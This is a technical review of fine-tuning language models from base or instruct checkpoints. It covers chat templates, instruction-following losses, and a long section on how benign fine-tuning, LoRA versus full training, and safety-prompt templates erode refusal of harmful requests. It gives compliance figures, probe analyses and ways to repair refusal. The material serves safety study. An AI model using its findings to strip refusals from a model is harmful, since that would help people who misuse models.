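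The strict score checks each reply as written. The loose score also accepts replies that pass after removing markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. For example, if the instruction is to write a letter entirely in lowercase, a reply that puts "Sure, here it is:" on its own line before the letter fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The strict score is more relevant if other software will read the model's output directly, because an extra line can break that software.

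Some studies count the prompts a model follows and others count individual instructions. Under the first method, a prompt with three instructions fails if the model misses one. GPT-4 scored 76.89% by prompt and 83.57% by instruction in the original strict test, so comparing changes within a study is safer than comparing scores from different studies.

### What a base checkpoint has to learn

*Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, says the base versions "do not know the predefined chat template". A base model must therefore learn from the fine-tuning data everything the template is used for, including when to stop generating text.

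In a Qwen model's pretraining data, a special token marks the end of each document. In a chat, the model must end its turn with a different token, and the serving software stops generating when that token appears. If the training answers don't include the end-of-turn token, fine-tuning doesn't train the model to produce it. The model may then finish its answer and keep generating, perhaps writing the user's next message.

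A model can also fail to learn the end marker when the training data includes it. Training software adds filler tokens, called padding, to make the examples in a batch equally long, and leaves them out of the loss. If the same token serves as both padding and end marker, the software may leave the end marker out of the loss too. AI Engineer's *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, a summary of a 2024 talk by Daniel Han of the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, lists this as a cause of endless generation.

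*LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model into an assistant with only 1,000 examples. It added a new end-of-turn token to every message, because the model might already have learned another meaning for the existing end-of-sequence token.

A base model can learn to respond through a chat template fairly quickly. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two instruction datasets and tested it along the way. After training on 5% of the first dataset, or roughly 3,750 examples, the model scored 81.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and many later checkpoints scored no higher.

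Writing code on request is a much narrower skill than following any format instruction a user might add. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a full instruction dataset gave better IFEval scores than training on a selected subset, even though selection helped on knowledge tests. The paper suggests that instruction following depends mainly on covering enough kinds of instruction. A domain dataset with one kind of question and one kind of answer covers very few kinds of instruction. A specialized model built from a base checkpoint should therefore learn to answer and stop, but it probably won't follow new format instructions unless developers add varied examples to the training data.

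System prompts set instructions for a whole conversation. If every training example has the same system prompt, or none, fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to change its behaviour when the prompt changes. If every example has only one question and one answer, fine-tuning doesn't teach it to handle follow-up questions either. The model may still be able to do both to some extent, because pretraining text contains plenty of dialogue.

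Tool calls need more exact training. In Qwen3's documented template, the system prompt lists the available functions and their arguments. To call one, the model writes a JSON object with the function's name and arguments between two tags. The software runs the function and returns the result as a special user message. Without training examples of this exchange, a specialist built from a base checkpoint may describe what it would look up instead of making the call. Some recent base models have an advantage because their midtraining included records of agents at work.

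### Template tokens that nobody has trained

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The instruct template's special tokens may already be in a base checkpoint's vocabulary but have embeddings that pretraining never adjusted. PyTorch's fine-tuning documentation gives this as a reason the Llama 3 base model uses a different prompt template from the instruct model. According to Han's talk, using the instruct template on the base model can produce invalid numbers in the weight updates.

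The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose chat and tool-call tokens were left at random values until midtraining. The smaller model, XS.2, still trained successfully, but in the larger M.1, the mismatch between these tokens and ordinary ones made training unstable. The developers solved this by starting each special token at the average of the ordinary tokens that spell it, then training only the input embeddings and output layer for 100 steps before continuing. Of the methods they tried, this gave the most stable training and the fewest format errors in tool calls.

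LoRA can leave untrained embeddings unchanged. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation says that people typically apply it only to a model's attention blocks. The embeddings and output layer then stay frozen, however long training runs. The rest of the network may partly adapt to a meaningless input embedding, but the frozen output layer may still make it hard for the model to produce the end-of-turn token.

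One solution is to train the embedding and output layers in full alongside LoRA, which takes considerably more memory. Another is to avoid new tokens. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that the default starting values for new tokens made full fine-tuning unstable, and that starting them from a copy of the end-of-sequence token's embedding fixed this. New tokens still worked poorly with LoRA, so the researchers removed their separator token from the data.

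A developer can also mark the turns in ordinary words. Unsloth's *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?* says base models work with plain instruction templates such as Alpaca's, but generally don't support conversational templates without extra setup. Developers who start from an instruct checkpoint and keep its template avoid all this work, because post-training has already trained the template's tokens.

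### What an instruct checkpoint can lose

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned three instruct checkpoints on four datasets of questions and tasks about tables. They updated all the weights, using the same learning rate for every model. These are the IFEval scores by instruction, under the strict rule:

| Fine-tuning data | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | OLMo 7B Instruct | Phi 3 Small Instruct |
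|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| TableLlama | 38.0 | 46.8 | 70.1 |
| TableLLM | 29.6 | 42.8 | 64.8 |
| TableBenchLLM | 31.8 | 45.2 | 63.3 |
| TableGPT | 31.4 | 48.9 | 70.0 |

Mistral lost between 21 and 29 points, OLMo changed little, and Phi improved with every dataset. MMLU scores changed by less than two points in all twelve cases, so a knowledge exam would not have shown Mistral's loss.

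Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the models themselves, but the data or the training settings must matter as well. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French study, fine-tuned the same Mistral checkpoint on instructions generated from domain documents, and the model's IFEval score rose.

A stable IFEval score also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a related task in a new format. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, the model must decide whether two entries refer to the same beer and answer yes or no in JSON. After training on the TableLlama data, OLMo's score on this test fell from 50.5 to 0, although its IFEval score rose slightly. Mistral's beer score fell from 97.2 to 25.8, while Phi's stayed at about 95. The beer score doesn't separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones, so format may be only part of the problem. On some other table tests, the researchers dropped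 the JSON requirement because fine-tuned models might ignore it, and used another model to extract the answers.

The largest losses in instruction following come from training on short factual answers. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small instruct models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about either engineering or recent biomedical articles. Standard fine-tuning lowered IFEval scores by 44.9 points on average, and by at least 33 in every case. SmolLM3-3B's score fell from 71% to 9% after the biomedical training. MMLU scores, which they measured by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points on average.

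The fine-tuned models had learned to give short answers from training answers that averaged about 30 tokens. The original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens. On IFEval, the typical reply shrank from 190 words to 20 after fine-tuning. When asked for the lowercase letter about voting, the original SmolLM3 wrote a full letter without capitals. The fine-tuned model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election," which is neither a letter nor all lowercase.

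The pass rate fell by 11 points on length instructions and by at least 55 on several other kinds, including formats and required openings and endings, so shorter responses alone don't explain the drop. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found similar shortening in Qwen3-4B, whose average response fell from 1,721 characters to 572, and also found large drops in IFEval scores with many fine-tuning methods.

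Much of this damage is avoidable. Shi and colleagues had each model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning, then trained it to stay close to those answers while it learned the new facts. The average IFEval loss shrank to 2.6 points, and the models learned about as many facts. In a simpler version that trained directly on saved answers, the loss was 4.0 points with the model's own answers and 7.4 with answers from the dataset. This fits the style conflict seen in reasoning models, where answers in another model's style did more harm.

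Even instruction data can lower the score, however. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to improve Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on IFEval by using LoRA on up to 5,000 examples it chose from a general instruction collection. In 15 rounds, every fine-tuned version ended below the original score of 47.3%. The agent attributed the lower scores to overly aggressive training settings, though that is its own diagnosis. It had also spent about eight rounds pursuing an improvement that didn't exist, because it was testing on only 50 prompts, which gave a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 2.1 points on all 541.

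These studies don't show that a base checkpoint would have done better. A base model trained on the same short answers would have had little chance to learn to follow the kinds of instructions IFEval tests. But the instruct checkpoint that scored 9% lost almost all of its advantage, so a developer who chooses an instruct checkpoint for its instruction following should test that ability again after fine-tuning. Continued pretraining on raw text can also weaken instruction following.

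Results that compare tool calling before and after domain fine-tuning seem to be lacking. The IFEval losses are a good reason to make that comparison, since a dataset of short answers gives the model no practice in making tool calls.

### When training and serving use different templates

A model can follow its format in the training software but fail once deployed. Unsloth describes gibberish, repeated output and replies that never end after people export a model to another program. Its *Troubleshooting and FAQs* names the wrong chat template as the most common cause. The model has learned to answer after one sequence of tokens, but the serving software sends a different one.

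Templates can also add text that the developer never typed. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces three of them. Qwen2.5's includes a system message that identifies the model as Qwen, Llama 3.1's includes a knowledge cutoff and a date, and Qwen3's includes an empty thinking block before the answer. A developer who builds training examples by hand may leave these out, and the serving software will then add them to the model's prompts.

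Another common error is a duplicated start-of-sequence token, which can happen when the template and the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, each add one. The prompt may look the same on screen with or without the duplicate, so AI Engineer's notes on Han's talk recommend inspecting the actual token sequence before training. Comparing that sequence with the one the serving software produces would also catch a mismatch between them.

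This problem can occur with either starting point, but it is easier to avoid with an instruct checkpoint, which usually comes with a template that the developer can leave unchanged. With a base checkpoint, the developer has to choose a template and make sure everyone who serves the model uses it.

### What constrained decoding changes

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to fit a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

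p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), for each permitted token x, with the sum over all permitted tokens y.

For a fixed format that a grammar can describe, constrained decoding makes base and instruction-tuned checkpoints equally reliable in form, unless the output hits its length limit before it is complete. If a claims record has an "urgent" field that must be true or false, the model can write nothing else there. It also can't omit a brace or begin with "Sure, here's the answer..." The software can stop as soon as the record is complete, even if the model never learned its end-of-turn token.

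The values in the record can still be wrong even when the output follows the grammar. If the model gives most of its probability to tokens that the grammar forbids, the software has to choose from tokens with low probability. Fine-tuning on the format should reduce this problem from either starting point. A grammar can also require at least five items in a list, and a model that can produce only three correct ones may invent the other two.

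Grammars have the same limitation with tool calls. A grammar can guarantee that the function exists and that its arguments have the right types, but it can't guarantee that the call is needed or that a value such as a customer number is correct. A grammar that applies from the first token also prevents reasoning models from working through the problem before they answer.

Instructions that users write at run time are even harder, because someone has to turn each one into a grammar, and many can't be expressed as one. With a lowercase-only grammar, SmolLM3's reply about voting might have become "please go and vote in the upcoming election", which would pass IFEval's check but wouldn't be the letter the user asked for.

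## How much of an instruct checkpoint's refusal behaviour survives fine-tuning?

An instruct checkpoint keeps anywhere from nearly all of its refusal behaviour to very little after fine-tuning, depending mainly on the training data. Checkpoints fine-tuned on school mathematics or medical exam questions usually refuse about as many harmful requests as before. After the same amount of training on general instruction data, which also contains nothing harmful, most answer noticeably more of these requests, and a few answer more than half.

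The usual measure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Nearly all the studies below fine-tune only instruct checkpoints, so they can't show whether a model fine-tuned from the base would refuse more or less often.

The problem has been known since Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* in 2023. They trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of everyday requests with answers. Alpaca raised harmful compliance from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly weakened refusals slightly less. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened them more.

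### 138 fine-tunes of eight models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used eight instruct checkpoints with 8 to 32 billion parameters: four Qwen3 models and one each from the Llama 3.1, Ministral, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The five datasets were Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca (programming requests), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

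They fine-tuned every model on every dataset with LoRA, using 1,600 examples, and repeated each run with three random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples. This produced 120 fine-tunes. The other 18 are full fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca.

Each fine-tuned model then responded to 288 harmful requests from two public test sets. A language model judged whether each response gave substantive help. Lectures and safe alternatives didn't count as compliance. A second judge from a different developer agreed on 98% of the responses, though no human checked them.

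Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes. LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 24 runs, on Dolly in 21, on Code-Alpaca in 18, on GSM8K in three and on MedQA in none. All 18 full fine-tunes weakened it.

These are the percentages of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered, with one figure for each seed:

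| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alpaca | 59.0, 34.4, 47.2 | 73.6, 81.2, 83.0 |
| Dolly | 57.6, 34.0, 44.1 | 68.8, 53.5, 84.4 |
| Code-Alpaca | 38.2, 42.7, 35.8 | 78.8, 79.9, 77.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | not run |
| MedQA | 1.4, 1.0, 1.0 | not run |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered two of the 288 requests. After LoRA training on Alpaca, it answered 170 with one seed and 99 with another. When asked how to rob a bank, the Alpaca model that answered 170 requests began a numbered plan, while the version trained on GSM8K still refused.

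The three GSM8K fine-tunes that weakened refusal all came from OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose from 1.0% to between 24% and 36%. Cao and colleagues don't explain why. But the same model was among those least affected by Code-Alpaca, so a dataset that leaves one model's refusals intact may still weaken another's.

The models also differed in how often they refused before fine-tuning. Ministral-8B already answered 24% of the harmful requests, and it answered between 77% and 92% after fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca. Qwen3-32B never answered more than 22%. The larger Qwen3 models generally lost less of their refusal behaviour than Qwen3-8B, but size may not be the reason. Alibaba trained the 8B and 14B versions to imitate larger Qwen3 models and gave the 32B version its own SFT and reinforcement learning.

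These results don't cover models that reason before they answer, since Cao and colleagues switched off thinking in the Qwen3 models that have it. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which always reasons first and answered 44% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca, it almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and they judged that its answers before and after training were not comparable.

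### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA in both models that Cao and colleagues trained with both methods. In Qwen3-8B, the range on the three instruction datasets was 23–34% with LoRA and 41–71% with full fine-tuning. But their LoRA runs updated only the attention layers and used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training fewer weights.

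Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found an even larger difference with very little data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over samples of Alpaca, and also measured its MMLU score:

| Training | Harmful compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 |
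| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 |

LoRA prevented nearly all of the loss of refusal behaviour at 100 examples, but much less of it at 5,000. It was more protective in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where harmful compliance after 5,000 examples was 9.1% with LoRA and 57.9% with full fine-tuning.

The full fine-tuning figures for Llama are hard to apply to normal practice, because the training badly damaged the model. It scored 28 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so it had lost nearly all measurable knowledge, and a developer would presumably discard it. The LoRA result at 5,000 examples is more worrying, because that model lost only about three points on MMLU and would probably pass an ordinary quality check.

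### Is specialized data safer?

GSM8K and MedQA look more like the data for a specialized model than Alpaca does, so it's tempting to conclude that specialization is mostly safe. Other results don't support this. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four instruct checkpoints with LoRA for one pass over data from up to five areas. They measured refusals on seven benchmarks and averaged them. The changes are in percentage points:

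| Model | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 fine-tunes. In all four models, training on mathematics again had little effect and training on Dolly had a large one, so that part of the pattern is fairly reliable. The effect of training on code ranged from almost nothing to a 64.5-point drop. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences between individual fine-tunes may be partly due to chance.

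Medical data lowered refusals by 16 to 24 points here but had no such effect in the MedQA runs, so a dataset's subject doesn't determine how much refusal survives. The form of the examples may matter more. Exam questions look nothing like harmful requests, whereas Alpaca and Dolly consist of direct requests that always get a direct answer.

Results for released medical models are also mixed. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, II-Medical-8B scored 4.50, while its parent model, Qwen3-8B, scored 5.60. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter pair. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general-purpose counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. The developers of these models used different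 data and methods, so the comparisons can't show which part of the training made the difference.

### The model still recognizes harmful requests

A model that complies with harmful requests more often may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them internally but answer anyway. Cao and colleagues used linear probes to find out which.

A model's internal state at a given layer and token is a list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns it into a single score,

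s = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Cao and colleagues fitted w and b on each original instruct checkpoint so that 432 harmful requests scored high and 432 harmless ones scored low. They then froze the probe and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, using new requests. To measure how well it still worked, they calculated the separation

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

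and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's. A result of 1, which they call a retention of 1, means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before.

They read the internal states at the last token of the user's request, where the model has just processed the whole request. They also read them at the last token of the chat template, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

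Retention at the end of the request was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tunes, including the Ministral-8B model that answered 92% of harmful requests. Median retention at the end of the template was 0.87 in the fine-tunes that kept refusal and 0.38 in those that weakened it. For Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, retention at the end of the template was 0.27 to 0.29 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 0.94 to 1.02 after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

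The separation shrank at the template because harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. In the fine-tunes with weakened refusal, the gap between the two means fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size. The spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the observed median of 0.38 for the separation.

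The requests whose scores changed most were generally the ones the fine-tuned model answered. The scale puts the original model's average harmless request at 0 and its average harmful request at 1. After Alpaca training, the score at the end of the template for a request to Llama-3.1-8B for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information for fraud scored 0.97 before training and 0.99 after, and the model refused it. The original model's scores hardly predicted which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, so the answered requests weren't simply borderline cases from the start.

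The change happens quickly. After 200 training examples, median retention at the template had fallen to 0.50 in the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, and harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

### What a linear probe cannot show

A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal states, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The shrinking signal at the end of the template might cause the weaker refusals, or some other change might cause both.

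Part of the change is unrelated to harm. They also trained a probe to tell long requests from short ones, and its separation at the end of the template fell to 0.72 in the fine-tunes that kept refusal and 0.58 in those that weakened it. Fine-tuning evidently alters this position in general, as expected when every training answer begins there. But the harmfulness signal follows the loss of refusal much more closely than the length signal does.

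The near-perfect results at the end of the request also depend partly on the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and a probe can pick up differences in style. On requests from other sources, the fine-tunes with weakened refusal had a median retention of 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 at the template. The signal is still better retained at the end of the request, but "intact" slightly overstates how much of it survives.

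### What this means for repair

Because the distinction between harmful and harmless requests mostly survives fine-tuning, a developer may only need to restore the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. That should take much less training than teaching the distinction again. Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%.

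Guo and colleagues also tried to show where the link breaks. They compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra refusal training before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. For each harmful request, they measured how strongly the model favoured opening words typical of refusals over those typical of compliance. When they copied the final layer's state at the start of the answer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the original preference for refusal returned.

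They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change, but the experiment doesn't establish this. After the final layer, the model only has to convert its state into token probabilities. Copying the original model's state at that point is therefore almost the same as copying its first word, wherever in the network the damage occurred. Cao and colleagues could already see the change by the halfway point of the network in five of their eight models, which suggests that it starts well before the final layer.

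In another test, Guo and colleagues forced the fine-tuned models' answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most extra refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. They take this as a sign that the models' knowledge of what is harmful survived. This is weak evidence, and weaker than the probe results, because a reply that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the request.

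A frozen probe might also serve as a monitor that flags harmful requests without changing the fine-tuned model, but it would need careful calibration. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, even in the original models. The probe at the end of the template flagged 97–99% of them, but it also flagged 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful.

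The template probe may be more useful for comparing several fine-tunes of the same model. It ranked them quite well by how much refusal they had lost, and it needs no generated answers or judge. But its retention values can't be compared across models. Some Gemma fine-tunes with values of 0.42 to 0.50 had lost less refusal than Qwen3-32B fine-tunes with values of 0.57 to 0.76.

### Templates at training and serving time

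The text around each request can matter as much as the dataset. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K with several templates and tested each resulting model with all of them. One was the plain chat template. Another added the safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. The table gives mathematics accuracy and harmful compliance on 400 direct harmful requests, both in percent:

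| Training template | Serving template | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5 | 18.1 |

Training and serving with the safety prompt gave the worst refusal behaviour of the four fine-tuned combinations. Training without the prompt and adding it only when serving kept nearly all the refusals but lowered accuracy by about three points. A plausible explanation is that training on about 7,000 mathematics problems under the safety prompt teaches the model to answer whatever follows that prompt. If the prompt never appears in training, it keeps its original association with refusing.

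The effect can be much larger with different prompt wording. When Lyu and colleagues put Alpaca's standard introduction inside the chat markup and used it for both training and serving, compliance with harmful requests rose from 4.8% to 46.4%. They trained on the same GSM8K problems that did little damage in most of Cao and colleagues' models.

The safety prompt had a similar effect with other training data and another model. Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuned with the plain template on the general instruction dataset OpenOrca, answered 36.3% of the harmful requests when served with that template and 2.5% with the safety prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on GSM8K, the figures were 22.8% and 4.5%. The GPT-3.5 result is stronger evidence about the prompt than about fine-tuning, because the original model already answered 27.3% with the plain template.

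How closely harmful requests resemble the training data also seems to matter. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. With the plain template, compliance with these requests rose from 4% to 22% after GSM8K training. The safety prompt kept it at 5%. A developer who tests only with standard harmful requests could miss a weakness on the kind of input the specialized model will receive.

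A developer can follow this advice and still keep to the usual rule that training and serving templates should match, by using the same special tokens and turn markers throughout and changing only the system prompt. However, these experiments used models from 2023, and a newer model may respond differently to a safety prompt.

### How far to trust a refusal score

A single safety score is weak evidence about a training method because scores can vary widely between random seeds. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, scores for the same model and dataset differed across three seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the difference was 31 points. The models always chose the most likely next token when answering, so these differences come from training, not random sampling.

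Randomness in generation adds to this variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined 150 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes over the data. Each checkpoint answered 440 unsafe requests, once by choosing the most likely token at every step and again with random sampling. When they sampled answers from the same checkpoint five times, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes over Dolly answered 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

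Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the base checkpoints. If they used those, the models had little refusal training to lose. The study is therefore better evidence about how much scores vary than about how much refusal an instruct checkpoint keeps.

The choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. Seth and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, after being fine-tuned on medical data, refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. AdvBench was the easier test for Lyu and colleagues' Llama 2 model, which was trained and served with the plain template. It answered 0.26% of AdvBench requests but 11% of the requests in their own set. No single test set is reliably the strictest, so a developer needs several.

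Refusal scores are also a poor measure of how harmful the answers are. When Fraser and colleagues asked for political insults, one fine-tuned Llama model replied with a bland remark about the economy, while a fine-tuned Mistral model wrote a list of abuse. The automated judge counted both replies as fulfilling the request.

For models that developers can fine-tune only through a company's service, the score also reflects safeguards they can't see. After Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's interface, it complied with harmful requests less often than the original model. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights doesn't get these safeguards.

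## What refusals does a model built from a base checkpoint have?

A model built from a base checkpoint may refuse some harmful requests even if its fine-tuning data contains no safety examples, but it probably refuses too few to be relied on. With about 200 refusals in the data, most of the models tested refuse at least 95% of direct harmful requests. The same models also refuse from about a tenth to three quarters of the harmless requests in tests designed to provoke such refusals. The rate depends heavily on how the developer words the refusals.

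### Refusals before any fine-tuning

A base checkpoint can refuse harmful requests even though nobody has trained it to. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a research post on the forum LessWrong, tested base models on 100 harmful requests, formatted so that the natural continuation was an assistant's reply. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

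So the base models were already distinguishing between the two kinds of request. They refused 48%, but they didn't necessarily help with the other 52%, since a base model that doesn't refuse may also ramble or write nonsense.

Newer base models may have learned some of these refusals from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web, but those conversations can't be the only source. In the comments below *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of its authors reports that Pythia 12B, trained on a text collection older than ChatGPT called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a chat with a helpful and polite AI assistant, with no mention of refusing, although many of the refusals were "incompetent". Ordinary text seems to be enough for a model to learn that assistants turn down some requests.

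Chatbot conversations in the pretraining data could still explain why newer base models refuse more often. The developers of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 disclose too little about that data to settle the question, a limitation the author acknowledges.

These refusals are a weak safeguard for a specialized model. They depend on the prompt, and fine-tuning on data in which every request gets an answer will probably remove some of them. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models, apparently from base checkpoints, and one of them answered at least 73% of unsafe requests after training on Dolly.

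### Is the refusal mechanism already there?

*Base LLMs refuse too* also found that the same internal direction controls refusal in the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, and that a direction computed from the chat version works in the base version too. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that the base checkpoint's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Gemma 2 9B instruct checkpoint.

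Both findings can be true, because one study transferred a direction from chat to base and the other from base to instruct. An instruct checkpoint refuses nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, so the difference between its average internal states on the two contains a strong refusal signal. A base checkpoint refuses only some of the harmful requests, and its states also reflect differences in topic and wording. The base's direction b might therefore be

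b = r + u

where r is the part that lies along the instruct checkpoint's refusal direction and u is everything else, at right angles to r.

Suppose, for illustration, that u is five times as long as r. Harmful and harmless requests in the base checkpoint still differ along r, the instruct checkpoint's direction. But the cosine of the angle between r and b, the base checkpoint's own direction, is only 1/√26, or about 0.2. Removing b from the instruct checkpoint's states would leave about 98% of its refusal signal. A base checkpoint can therefore already contain the distinction that refusal depends on, even though its own direction is nearly useless for removing refusal from the instruct checkpoint.

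The smallest model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, also fits this account, since the base's refusal direction transfers quite well to the instruct checkpoint in Du and colleagues' data. LLaMA 1 7B, which Meta trained on text from before ChatGPT's release, seems to be different. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that chat training did not simply reinforce an existing mechanism in this model, unlike in the two newer ones.

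For a recent base checkpoint, then, teaching refusals may take little data, much as restoring them does in a fine-tuned instruct checkpoint.

### How many safety examples does it take?

Two safety-related examples in the prompt can be enough to keep a base model from complying with most harmful requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, gave the base checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 a prompt with three ordinary requests and two safety-related ones, each with a suitable answer. Without fine-tuning, the models complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in two test sets.

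*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the broadest fine-tuning study, trained 15 base checkpoints with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each. Of these examples, 1,800 were everyday requests from Alpaca. The other 200 were harmful requests on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and illegal weapons, each answered with a standard refusal.

After this training, 13 of the 15 models complied with 5% or fewer of the harmful requests in XSTest, a safety test set described below. The two smallest, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, complied with 10% and 17%. Results on a second set of harmful requests were similar.

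Si and colleagues didn't run the same training without the 200 safety examples, so their study can't show how many of the refusals come from those examples. Cao and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Their Llama-3.1-8B instruct checkpoint answered between 34% and 59% of harmful requests after LoRA training on Alpaca alone. Si and colleagues trained the base checkpoint of the same model on slightly more Alpaca data plus the 200 safety examples, and it answered 1% or 2%. The test sets differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Including some safety examples seems to matter more than starting from a checkpoint that already refuses, at least when the rest of the training data is general instructions.

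These low figures are for direct requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base checkpoints on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, and also tested them on four benchmarks that include disguised or manipulative requests. When the safety examples were ordinary refusals with explanations, Llama complied with an average of 21% of these requests and Mistral with 16%. A few hundred safety examples are therefore enough for obvious cases, but people who deliberately try to misuse the model will still succeed fairly often.

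### Harmless requests that the model refuses

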